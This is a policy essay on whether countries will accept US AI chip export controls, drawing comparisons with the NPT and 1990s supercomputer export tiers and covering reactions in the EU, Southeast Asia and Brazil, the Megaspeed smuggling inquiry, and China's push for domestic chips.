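GAO (1998) says the third tier included some countries that might pose security and proliferation risks. Sales of computers above 10,000 MTOPS to that tier could also require safeguards at the buyer's site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*. All these limits applied to individual machines, so no country had a quota. 7,000 MTOPS is only 7 billion operations a second, and a single H100 can do thousands of times as many at the precision scientists use.

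NPT membership did not determine a country's tier. Egypt, a party since 1981, was in tier 3 with India, Pakistan and Israel, while Brazil was in tier 2 before it joined in 1998. A country that had given up nuclear weapons under the NPT could therefore face tighter limits on computers than one that had not yet joined.

The tiers seem never to have caused a lasting international dispute like the one over nuclear supply, which counts against the idea that restricted states need a treaty or a promise in return before they will accept export controls. But the limits also loosened quickly, so a country that disliked its tier had to wait only a few years for a machine that had once been out of reach. By 1996 Cray was openly marketing much more advanced machines in India. In 1999 the government doubled the tier 2 threshold to 20,000 MTOPS and expected to raise it above 30,000 after a six-month review,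 according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Ordinary processors were improving so fast that the old limits would soon have covered common business computers, which American manufacturers wanted to sell.

The supercomputer rules also had indirect support from the NPT. They had no treaty of their own, but one of their main purposes was to keep other states from building nuclear weapons, a goal nearly every government had already endorsed by joining the NPT. The United States can defend the chip controls in a similar way where they aim to keep AI out of weapons programmes. That defence does not extend to preserving American technological superiority, which BIS also cites, because no other country has signed a treaty to preserve it.

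## How restricted countries have responded to chip controls

American officials ranked countries for computer exports in the 1990s and met little lasting protest, but the European Commission objected to the AI Diffusion Rule on the day it was released in January 2025. Most governments affected by the chip controls have since complained mildly and cooperated with Washington. China has resisted more strongly, as have companies that smuggle chips or rent them to Chinese customers.

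### Objections to the tiers in 2025

Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners responsible for technology and trade, objected to the rule on the EU's behalf. It put ten EU members in the top tier and the other 17 in the middle one, which would have divided a single market. A cloud company in Warsaw would have faced a quota that its competitor in Berlin did not. The commissioners argued that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits because it was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk".

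Some governments also complained on their own behalf. Poland, which hosted about 10,000 American troops, objected to being placed in a lower tier than Spain. Swiss officials raised the matter with Washington. In its trade talks that spring, India asked for the kind of access to American technology that allies such as Australia and Japan had.

These objections were mostly about which tier a country was placed in. The Commission's argument implied that limits would be reasonable for a country that was a security risk. The Non-Aligned Movement goes further in its complaint about nuclear trade, rejecting discrimination between states in principle. The protests of 2025 are therefore weak evidence of whether countries would accept a tiered system, but they do show that friendly countries resent a low rank.

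When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, it said "second-tier status" would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. It also cited the burden on American companies, and Nvidia had lobbied hard against the rule, so it is hard to tell how much the foreign complaints influenced the decision.

### First replies from Southeast Asia

Singapore responded to the November 2026 rule on the day it went on public display. According to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026), the government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. It was also discussing the rule's details with American officials and its likely effects with companies.

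The statement defended Singapore's reputation without endorsing the American rule. In February 2025 a Singaporean minister had told parliament that the country enforces multilateral export controls but is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral ones. Singapore has still acted against suspected smugglers. It detained an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company under American investigation, and in September 2025 it asked Washington for help with the case. It says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

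Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the government was "prepared" for the rule. Kirida said Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China and would look more closely at the companies involved, especially data centres. The government has so far only promised this scrutiny. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes a Bangkok firm, OBON, that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in an alleged smuggling scheme. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total.

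Malaysia started its latest checks before the rule appeared. On 13 November its trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether companies had re-exported any chips they had imported and, if so, whether they had done so lawfully. The ministry had already tightened the law in July 2025, days after press reports that Washington was planning chip limits for Malaysia and Thailand. Since then, anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips through Malaysia has needed a Malaysian permit. This was a real change in conduct, but the United States still imposed its licence requirement on Malaysia 16 months later.

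Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment, including in data centres. Ang reports that Indonesian officials had already raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026, as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks with the processors missing, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there.

### Brazil's reaction and its critics at home

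Brazil's government was assessing the chip rule's impact the day after its release, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Relations with Washington were already bad. *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump* (Galão, 2026) lists the rule as one of three disputes that flared up that week, along with new American tariffs and President Trump's demand that the Philippines stop importing Brazilian food.

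Brazil asked the World Trade Organization to investigate the tariffs. The United States blocked the request on 24 November, but under WTO rules it cannot block a second one, which Brazil is expected to make in December. The complaint does not cover chips. Brazil is evidently willing to bring a formal complaint against the United States, so its decision not to bring one over chips yet may mean that it cares more about the tariffs or thinks a complaint about chips is less likely to succeed.

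The rule could affect Brazil considerably. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) points out that BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no specific evidence of diversion there. The Brazilian government plans to spend about 1 billion reais on a public supercomputer that may need thousands of advanced chips. Depending on the model it chooses, it could have the money and a supplier but still have to wait for an American licence.

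Brazil also offers tax incentives to attract data centres. American-owned companies, which are exempt from the country licence, could use these incentives more easily than Brazilian ones. It is uncertain whether they will be able to, however. Galão reports that Trump wants to stop American companies from building data centres abroad and has threatened to tax those that do.

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was already arguing for technological independence before the rule. *Lula defende IA brasileira para sair de disputa entre EUA e China* (Erlich, 2026) reports that in September he presented Brazilian AI as a way out of the contest between the United States and China, and called for national control over critical minerals and rare earths. Queiroz sees a contradiction in this policy because Brazil wants its own AI capacity but depends on chips whose sale another country controls.

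Some of the sharpest criticism is aimed at the Brazilian government. Aragon (2026), in *Brasil na mira da guerra dos chips*, an opinion piece on the Brazilian site Jornal GGN, argues that Brazil knew its vulnerabilities but had built no protection against them when the American decision came. This is one commentator's view and does not establish what most Brazilians think. Under Article IV, developing countries complain of broken promises of assistance, and providing the assistance might satisfy them. Aragon's complaint is about dependence, which a guaranteed supply of American chips would not resolve, because an American government could end the guarantee.

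### Whether cooperation means agreement

The four Southeast Asian governments could be cooperating because they agree that chips should not reach China through their ports. They also have domestic reasons to act against smugglers, who often lie to customs officials and suppliers. Such lying is a crime under local law regardless of US policy, and Singapore's economy depends heavily on its reputation for honest business.

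But a government that thought the rule unfair would probably have said much the same. The country's data centres run mostly on American chips, BIS will decide its companies' licence applications, and the rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions. The Eco-Business opinion piece *The US-China AI chip war* describes two dilemmas for Southeast Asia: whether to align its technology with either great power, and how to prevent illegal diversion. A country can work hard to prevent diversion because it wants to avoid choosing sides.

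An episode in Malaysia fits this explanation. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. American officials noticed, and the minister's office withdrew the remarks within about a day. Two months later Malaysia introduced its permit requirement. Neither step suggests much enthusiasm for American policy, although the government may have concluded that the Huawei announcement was premature.

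Better evidence would come from cases where cooperation disadvantaged a country or was no longer necessary. If BIS refused many licences and Malaysia still enforced its permits strictly, that would suggest Malaysia agreed with the purpose of the controls. If Thailand switched to Chinese chips as soon as they were good enough, that would suggest it had cooperated out of dependence. The November 2026 rule has been in force for just over two weeks, so neither test has been possible. The Gulf states have needed licences for three years and have mostly used that time to bargain for more chips. Even China has been under the controls for only four years, a short time compared with how long it takes to build a chip industry.

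### Megaspeed and the trade in restricted chips

Megaspeed became one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia within a few years. According to Grunewald, it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

Megaspeed put many of these chips in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal before the November 2026 rule if Megaspeed was not Chinese-owned. Its ownership was in doubt, however, because Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

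American officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending chips into China, which would have been illegal. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. At Megaspeed's average price, the missing chips would have cost about $1.7 billion. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. However, Nvidia had told officials that it visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

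Ang gives a larger figure, $7.5 billion, as the value of chips that Megaspeed allegedly channelled to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries. Grunewald traces the figure to two people who know a Megaspeed executive. They said the executive had helped arrange shipments of that value through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 restricted chips into China. It is unclear how many of those chips were Megaspeed's, so the $7.5 billion should not be added to the $4.6 billion or treated as the company's total.

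The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to American authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Public Trust Tracker listed no charges as of 1 December 2026. The case became a political crisis in November, when Nvidia's chief executive resigned after admitting a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026). BIS released its new rule four days later.

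Megaspeed is one of several alleged routes around the controls. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that Chinese universities on American blacklists also obtained Nvidia chips.

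Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make up almost half of China's AI compute. By comparison, only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the licences that Washington began to allow in December 2025. These estimates are rough because people try to hide the trade, but they suggest that the controls have constrained China much less than the rules alone would imply.

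The trade in restricted chips is weaker evidence of what governments think. Companies smuggle the chips because Chinese buyers pay well for them, and would probably smuggle them even if every government in the region supported the controls. Indonesia was searching Megaspeed's offices while Chinese companies were looking for more chips to rent. The evidence fits weak enforcement better than deliberate defiance by the governments of Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand.

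### China's move to its own chips

Since 2025, China has discouraged its companies from buying some of the chips that the United States allows them to have. In July of that year, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed to meet US limits. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In September, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. Reuters reported in November that China was requiring new data centres with state funding to use Chinese chips.

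Beijing was also slow to let in the more powerful H200. Chinese customs officials held back the first shipments in January 2026 before the government approved some purchases. That may be partly why so few have arrived, although American conditions on sales have probably also reduced the number.

China had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It created a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and added a third round of about $47 billion in May 2024. The controls helped this policy by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips that they might otherwise have rejected as too slow or too hard to program. The controls also hindered the policy, because Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

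Chinese chip production is still far from replacing imports, which helps explain why Chinese companies keep renting and smuggling Nvidia chips while their government promotes Huawei's. Beijing may be willing to accept a few years of scarcity to build an industry that no foreign government can cut off. A developer such as Moonshot has to compete this year, so it has much more reason to look for American chips.

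The other restricted countries cannot easily copy this response. Brazil and Malaysia could fund chip design or packaging, but neither could build a full advanced chip industry on its own within a decade. Their most realistic substitute would be Chinese chips, which would leave them dependent on a different foreign supplier.

### Peaceful uses at the UN General Assembly

At the United Nations, China has also broadened the old complaint about nuclear suppliers to cover peaceful technology in general. In *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), a resolution China proposed, the General Assembly recognised the "inalienable right" of all states to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Both phrases come from Article IV of the NPT, which applies them to nuclear energy.

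The Assembly adopted this text, resolution 76/234, on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. The votes in favour were a clear majority of those cast for or against, but came from only about 40 percent of the UN's 193 members. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Cameroon, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. None of the five countries that BIS named in November 2026 was on the list. The first American chip rule came ten months after the vote, so these countries had no chip controls to protest against at the time.

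The UN General Assembly adopted further versions of the resolution in December 2022 and December 2024. The 2024 version, which has the same title, is more pointed about export controls. In 2021 the Assembly had expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. In 2024 it called the restrictions "undue and increasing", extended the complaint to exports to any member state, and singled out "unilateral coercive measures" that violate international law. It also objected to attempts to impose such measures through non-proliferation control arrangements.

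The 2024 resolution is milder than the 2021 one on participation in control arrangements. The 2021 resolution said that these arrangements should be open to all states, which would have meant opening the Nuclear Suppliers Group to any country that wanted to join. The 2024 resolution calls only for them to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". Neither resolution mentions AI or chips.

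After the resolution was adopted for the fourth time, on 3 December 2026 in New York, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun linked it to AI. He said that AI was widening the technological gap between rich and poor countries and that nobody wanted a "technological iron curtain" of export controls, Xinhua reported. Guo said the resolution had again passed with a high vote but gave no numbers.

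These General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the 2021 and 2024 texts urge states to drop restrictions that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". That phrase has some legal force for nuclear trade under Article IV, but little for AI chips unless China's WTO complaint succeeds.

China could also be accused of inconsistency, because it restricts its own exports of rare earths. *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents the resolutions as a way to protect every member state's right to use science and technology peacefully. That right would apply equally to a foreign manufacturer that needs Chinese metals for hospital scanners.

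Voting for such a resolution is an easy way for developing countries to record a grievance, and it does not stop them from working with the United States. Kazakhstan sponsored the 2021 resolution and joined Pax Silica in 2026, even though its companies have needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023.

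## Whether acceptance of the NPT predicts acceptance of chip controls

Most states have accepted the NPT's unequal terms for decades. That record predicts acceptance of an unequal distribution of compute only if states' reasons for accepting the nuclear order also apply to chips. The main possible reasons are the security that states gained from each other's restraint, the benefits they received, pressure from powerful states, and a belief that the rule was right. Only pressure clearly applies to compute today, and it depends on American chips having no good substitute.

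### How slowly states came round to the NPT

In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence, expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Four of them, China, India, Israel and South Africa, eventually built one. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, though Japan ratified it only in 1976.

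The treaty's membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. Bunk compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". South Africa joined in 1991, after giving up six warheads. France and China joined in 1992, although the treaty had always allowed them to keep their weapons. Brazil did not join until 1998, thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, and India, Pakistan and Israel are still outside. If chip controls also took thirty years to win over their last important critics, they would have to remain in place into the 2050s.

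The chip controls have now been in force for four years and two months, almost exactly as long as the NPT had been when India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Later that year the CIA saw a general erosion of support for the treaty, and few people would have guessed that it would eventually have 191 parties. So the mostly mild reaction to chip controls so far is weak evidence of how governments will behave in twenty years, and loud protests would not have been much better evidence.

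Membership is also an imperfect sign of acceptance. Romania joined the NPT at the start, but its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, told a foreign visitor in 1975 that the treaty had solved nothing. "If we decide to produce them, we will produce them," Ceaușescu said of nuclear weapons. In 1983 he ordered Romanian scientists to extract plutonium from spent fuel, and they succeeded two years later. Gheorghe (2019) found the record of the conversation in Romanian archives and describes these events in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*.

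### What the treaty itself changed

The NPT could have many members simply because most countries never wanted a bomb. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why this is hard to rule out. Some governments had no interest in nuclear weapons and joined gladly. Others wanted weapons but gave in to their allies, or joined under one leader and regretted it under the next. Researchers can't tell these governments apart, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to pretend it doesn't.

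Of thirteen earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among NPT members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to improve on these studies in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, then matched similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. They estimated the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

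The matching can only account for what researchers can measure, so a hidden desire for weapons could still explain some of the difference. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. The treaty probably restrained some states that would otherwise have tried to get a bomb.

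This finding supports chip controls less than it might seem to, because Fuhrmann and Lupu compared members of a treaty with non-members, and the chip controls have no members. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, optimists about the NPT argue that the treaty gives states information about what others are doing, which makes cheating riskier, and that domestic politics helps hold governments to it. Neither mechanism applies to Malaysia under the chip controls, because its government has made no commitment and does not see its neighbours' licence applications.

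An even more important difference is that much of the NPT's membership never wanted a bomb and gave up almost nothing by accepting the rule. Almost every government, however, has an interest in compute. Even a country with no plans to train a leading model wants data centres, or at least the services they provide. Countries are therefore less likely to accept chip controls than they were to accept the NPT, even setting aside the four explanations.

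### Security from other states' restraint

If states gave up the bomb because their rivals did, they should be less willing to comply when others break the rules. Kaplow (2014) tested this idea with data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation rules. It found strong support for the theory that members judge an institution by its track record, and that the record matters most where each state's restraint depends on everyone else's. Saudi Arabia's crown prince applied the same logic in 2018, when he promised to follow suit "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb.

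There is good evidence that countries valued the treaty because it restrained other states, though this explanation fits some countries much better than others. That restraint was probably the most valuable thing the treaty could offer states that had a dangerous neighbour and could build a bomb. It mattered less to states such as Tonga, which had no prospect of an arms race with its neighbours.

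The explanation works only for a technology that does more harm in a rival's hands than good in one's own. As the two-state example showed, ordinary compute does not meet this condition, although the most dangerous AI systems might. Neighbours mostly have an incentive to build data centres rather than hold back, because a state that limits them can lose customers to one that doesn't, which was not true of giving up the bomb. If Malaysia limits its data centres, investors can build in Indonesia or Thailand, and Malaysia loses business without becoming safer.

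A government could still value limits on a few very large training projects, particularly if an accident elsewhere persuaded it that such projects were dangerous. But it would want those limits to apply first to the United States and China, which have most of the computing power required.

### Benefits and the rivalry behind them

The superpowers started sharing nuclear technology more than a decade before the NPT, to compete with each other. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) traces the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s to Soviet "competitive shaming". The Soviet Union embarrassed the United States in front of its allies and clients, and the United States offered them civilian technology to keep them loyal. The two governments then tried to outdo each other's offers, and only later cooperated on the IAEA and put safeguards on what they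 supplied.

This sequence makes it hard to credit the treaty's bargain with all of the benefits. Countries were already getting research reactors and training before the treaty because two rivals wanted their friendship. The American and Chinese offers on AI look rather like this early stage. Such benefits can earn a supplier goodwill, but a country that takes them has not necessarily accepted any limit on itself.

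Benefits can explain acceptance only if they are worth more to the state than what it gives up and the state risks losing them by breaking the rule. The NPT could meet both conditions because countries gave up bombs and received something different, usually modest help with reactors and cancer treatment. The most obvious reward for accepting limits on chips is more chips, so a supplier that gives this reward also weakens the limits.

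Rented compute and access to models come closest to a separate reward. They let a country use AI without owning the hardware, much as fuel supply lets it generate nuclear power without an enrichment plant. Washington has already shown with Anthropic's models that it can interrupt such access overnight. A hospital trust in Kuala Lumpur might still find this an adequate substitute for ownership, but a government that wants its own AI industry would not.

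Benefits could help win some acceptance of chip controls, mainly in countries that want AI services more than they want to own data centres. At present, they are too uncertain and too loosely tied to compliance to have even the modest effect that peaceful-use assistance had on acceptance of the NPT.

### Pressure from powerful states

Bell (2023), in *The Washington Quarterly*, puts American power first among the foundations of successful non-proliferation. The United States used its military, economic and civilian nuclear strength to change what a state could expect to gain from seeking a bomb. It imposed heavy penalties on some states that tried and persuaded reluctant states to join the treaty. Before the 1995 extension conference, American officials made thousands of diplomatic approaches, and the State Department gave Pacific island leaders air tickets and hotel rooms so they could come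 to New York.

This pressure worked on South Korea but only partly on Pakistan. Both wanted French reprocessing plants in the 1970s, and the Ford administration pressed France not to sell to either. South Korea, which depended on American troops for its defence, gave up its plan to buy one. Pakistan lost its plant too, but built a bomb with enrichment technology obtained largely by smuggling.

The United States also eased its pressure on Pakistan when it needed Pakistani help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme, "We will now set that aside for the time being." The historian Hal Brands quotes him in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews of research on non-proliferation. In the same collection, the political scientist Julia Macdonald suspects that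 the United States would have pushed Israel and South Africa harder if they had been less strategically important to it.

Pressure works only if the powerful state has something the target cannot easily get elsewhere, and keeps using that leverage even when doing so conflicts with its other interests. The United States has plenty of leverage over most chip buyers. Malaysian data centres run mainly on American chips, and no other country can yet supply replacements at scale. This dependence probably best explains why Southeast Asian governments have cooperated so far.

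Washington's consistency on chip controls is more doubtful. The United States never wanted to sell nuclear weapons, so it gave up nothing by refusing. Every refused chip order costs an American company money, and that company can lobby to change the rules. In four years the United States has drafted worldwide quotas, abandoned them, allowed some sales to China and extended licensing to five more countries. A government that dislikes its treatment can reasonably hope that the next change will favour it, which encourages it to tolerate the controls for now rather than accept them permanently.

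### Belief that the rule was right

Sweden is among the best cases for the role of belief. It was neutral, had no formal American guarantee, and had a serious nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s. It dropped the programme in the 1960s after strong opposition inside the governing party, and joined the NPT in 1970. But cost and an expectation that the United States might help in a war anyway also mattered, so the effect of belief cannot be isolated even in this case.

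A government that doesn't believe seeking a bomb is wrong may still join the NPT to protect its reputation. CSIS includes the fear of becoming an international pariah among the reasons a reluctant state might have joined. That fear depends on enough other people thinking that seeking a bomb is wrong, and by the 1990s most governments at least said it was.

A state can believe that nuclear weapons are too dangerous to spread without believing that the NPT is fair. *A Broken Bargain*, by the British research group BASIC, argues that the treaty's legitimacy depends on nuclear and non-nuclear states each seeing the other group keep its promises. It quotes the UN's disarmament chief, who told the 2026 Review Conference that non-proliferation and disarmament are two sides of the same coin. Three review conferences in a row have failed, yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the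 treaty. States that think the treaty is unfair have stayed in it, presumably because they still don't want more nuclear powers.

Chip controls would need a similar belief about advanced AI chips, and there is no sign of one. Nuclear weapons are for threatening or killing people, and few governments will publicly defend wanting them, but governments compete openly to host data centres. The countries that voted with China at the General Assembly have endorsed a right to peaceful technology, which runs counter to such a belief.

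American officials have also given other countries few reasons to believe that chip controls are right. A Brazilian minister might agree that AI should not help anyone make a biological weapon, but has no reason to think it right that the United States should keep its technological superiority, which BIS also gives as an aim. A norm against particular uses, or against training systems that nobody can control, is easier to imagine. But it would have to bind American companies too, and it would not by itself justify refusing a bank 1,000 chips.

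### The missing common enforcer

The two superpowers enforced the nuclear rules together, and *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that this cooperation may have been essential. The paper combines two older views of the NPT, as a grand bargain that most states wanted and as a cartel that powerful states imposed. In its mathematical model of proliferation, the nonproliferation rule can spread widely only if the superpowers cooperate to coerce the states that still want a bomb. That coercion is practical only if most other states comply willingly.

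Suppose, for illustration, that coercing one state takes one unit of resources, and that each superpower would give up at most ten units to stop proliferation. One superpower acting alone would coerce at most ten states, and two sharing the burden equally would coerce at most twenty. Neither is enough if fifty states want the bomb. Coercion is also harder if one superpower refuses to help, because a state that loses American aid can ask Moscow to replace it. Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' cooperation "collusion" because it stops them from undercutting each other as well as dividing the burden.

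They checked the argument against the negotiation of the NPT and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They found support for the model's predictions and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation. The superpowers also cooperated a good deal in practice. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* lists shared intelligence, joint work on export rules and regular meetings, and says non-nuclear states complained of "superpower collusion".

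In August 1977, for example, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellite images confirmed the preparations, and Western governments pressed South Africa to stop. South Africa did not carry out the test, although it went on to build six nuclear weapons in secret. The Soviet Union surprisingly chose to cooperate with the United States, even though South Africa was anti-communist and it could have used the discovery simply to embarrass the West.

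China's position under the chip controls is almost the reverse of the Soviet Union's under the NPT. The treaty let the Soviet Union keep its arsenal while restricting its rivals' allies, above all West Germany. The chip controls mainly target China, so asking China to help enforce them would be like asking the Soviet Union to enforce a treaty that let only the United States keep nuclear weapons. China also sells AI technology, and each country that the United States restricts is a possible customer.

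Whether that could change depends on why the superpowers cooperated. Coe and Vaynman trace their collusion to bad experiences with allies that had acquired the bomb. France became a difficult member of NATO, and China broke with the Soviet Union. No American or Chinese partner has yet become dangerous to its patron because of its compute. If a client state's AI systems caused a disaster, Washington and Beijing might both see more reason to limit other states.

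Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the argument in Maddux and Macdonald, doubts that troublesome allies were the main cause. He thinks it mattered more that the Soviet Union was nearing strategic parity, since both superpowers were now vulnerable and wanted to stabilise their relations. The Kremlin's main worry was Germany. If Nuti is right, the prospect for compute controls is worse, because they are meant to prevent China from reaching parity and so would delay the condition under which the rivals might start to cooperate.

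Gheorghe's history of the nuclear market, which divides the nuclear age by how intensely the great powers competed, fits both accounts. Seven of the ten states that ever built nuclear weapons did so between 1945 and 1974, when superpower rivalry was fierce and suppliers undercut each other. Two followed between 1975 and 1990, after the superpowers had helped create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and only North Korea has done so since. The slowdown may have other causes, including the NPT itself and the likelihood that the most determined states had built their bombs early. But the case studies show that buyers lost options as suppliers began to coordinate.

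Even the nuclear partnership between the superpowers is now in trouble. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that a three-way arms race between the United States, Russia and China could undo non-proliferation. Years earlier, Macdonald had asked whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. If China doesn't help restrict nuclear weapons, which it has an interest in keeping scarce, it is unlikely to help restrict chips that it wants for itself.

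### Reasons to expect chip controls to last anyway

The United States may not need a partner like the Soviet Union to control chips. By the 1970s it had to coordinate with France, West Germany and the Soviet Union because all of them could sell nuclear technology. Almost all the companies in the chip supply chain that Belfield describes are in the United States or in places that rely on it for protection, such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. Gheorghe argues that a market with one dominant power is the easiest to regulate. The market for the best chips is much closer to that than the nuclear market was.

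This is a serious argument for expecting compliance, and it holds even if the excluded states think the controls unfair and China does not help. But it depends on the allied suppliers continuing to enforce the controls, which give China a very strong reason to build an alternative.

Obsolescence also helps the controls. A state that has obtained enough plutonium-239 for a bomb can keep it almost indefinitely, because its half-life is about 24,000 years, but chips lose their relative value within a few years. If the best chips double in speed every two years, a stockpile of 50,000 of today's best will match only 12,500 new ones in four years. A country therefore cannot escape the controls by buying heavily once, and must stay on good terms with its supplier.

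Obsolescence makes chip controls harder to sustain at a fixed level. A new chip that Washington withholds this year will be ordinary in four years, and better algorithms let developers do more with old hardware. The United States quickly loosened its limits on supercomputers in the 1990s for this reason. That made the limits easier to tolerate, since a state can put up with being a few years behind much more easily than being permanently behind, but it also meant that they held nobody back for long.

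States also have a common interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its case for non-proliferation on this interest and argues that governments should treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium. It proposes licences that record where each chip goes, inspections, tamper-evident cameras in data centres, and chips that can report their location and disable themselves if moved across a forbidden border.

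A government that dislikes American dominance could still support keeping advanced chips from terrorist groups, just as many critics of the NPT support guarding uranium. China does not want a terrorist group to have an AI system that can design a pathogen. Cooperation between Washington and Beijing is more plausible on this than on any other part of chip policy, and it could lead to a rule that other countries accept because it protects them.

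But the argument supports a narrower set of controls than the United States has. Hendrycks and colleagues define "rogue actors" as terrorist groups and small pariah states, and China is neither. Yet their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends chips on to China. They don't explain why Singapore or China should see such a shipment as a terrorist danger. Restrictions on Chinese companies need a justification other than the common interest in stopping terrorism.

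It is also unclear how well chip controls would stop terrorists. Misusing an existing open model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, and far fewer than the November 2026 rule's threshold. Chip controls are better suited to stopping large projects, which only a state or a rich company is likely to attempt.

The strategy relies on threats instead of consent to manage relations between the great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to refuse any large disadvantage in AI and to sabotage a rival's project if it seems close to giving the rival decisive power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It may or may not keep the peace, but it implies that China, the main excluded state, will not accept the disadvantage that chip controls impose on it. China can therefore share the interest in stopping terrorists and still resist the controls over the long term.

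### If Chinese chips become good substitutes

The four explanations predict similar behaviour while buyers have no alternative, so they are hard to tell apart. Their predictions would differ if a data centre in Johor could buy Chinese chips in large numbers, at a similar cost for the same work, with software its customers could use. Huawei is far from offering that today. The table shows what each explanation predicts for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil.

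| Why countries comply | What they should do if Chinese chips are good substitutes |
|---|---|
| Security from others' restraint | Hold back from dangerous projects while rivals do, then buy freely once a rival breaks away |
| Benefits received | Ask both suppliers for better terms and stay with the more generous one |
| Pressure | Stop complying where chips were Washington's main leverage, and comply longer where it also provides defence or markets |
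| Belief that the rule is right | Apply the same limits to Chinese chips, even at some cost |

Malaysia's permit requirement for exporting American AI chips would be a useful test of whether its government believes such chips are dangerous in the wrong hands. A government that believed this would want similar checks on equally powerful Chinese chips. If Malaysia checked only American chips, the most likely reason would be American pressure.

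Romania's experience suggests that buyers will play competing suppliers against each other. In the 1970s it wanted hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from spent fuel. According to Gheorghe, it approached Britain, France, Sweden and West Germany to put pressure on the United States. American officials worried that Romania would get the equipment elsewhere and moved towards a contract, and France then made a counteroffer. Romania bought from France in 1978, at a much better price and with less intrusive inspections, and did not have to leave the NPT or denounce American policy to do so.

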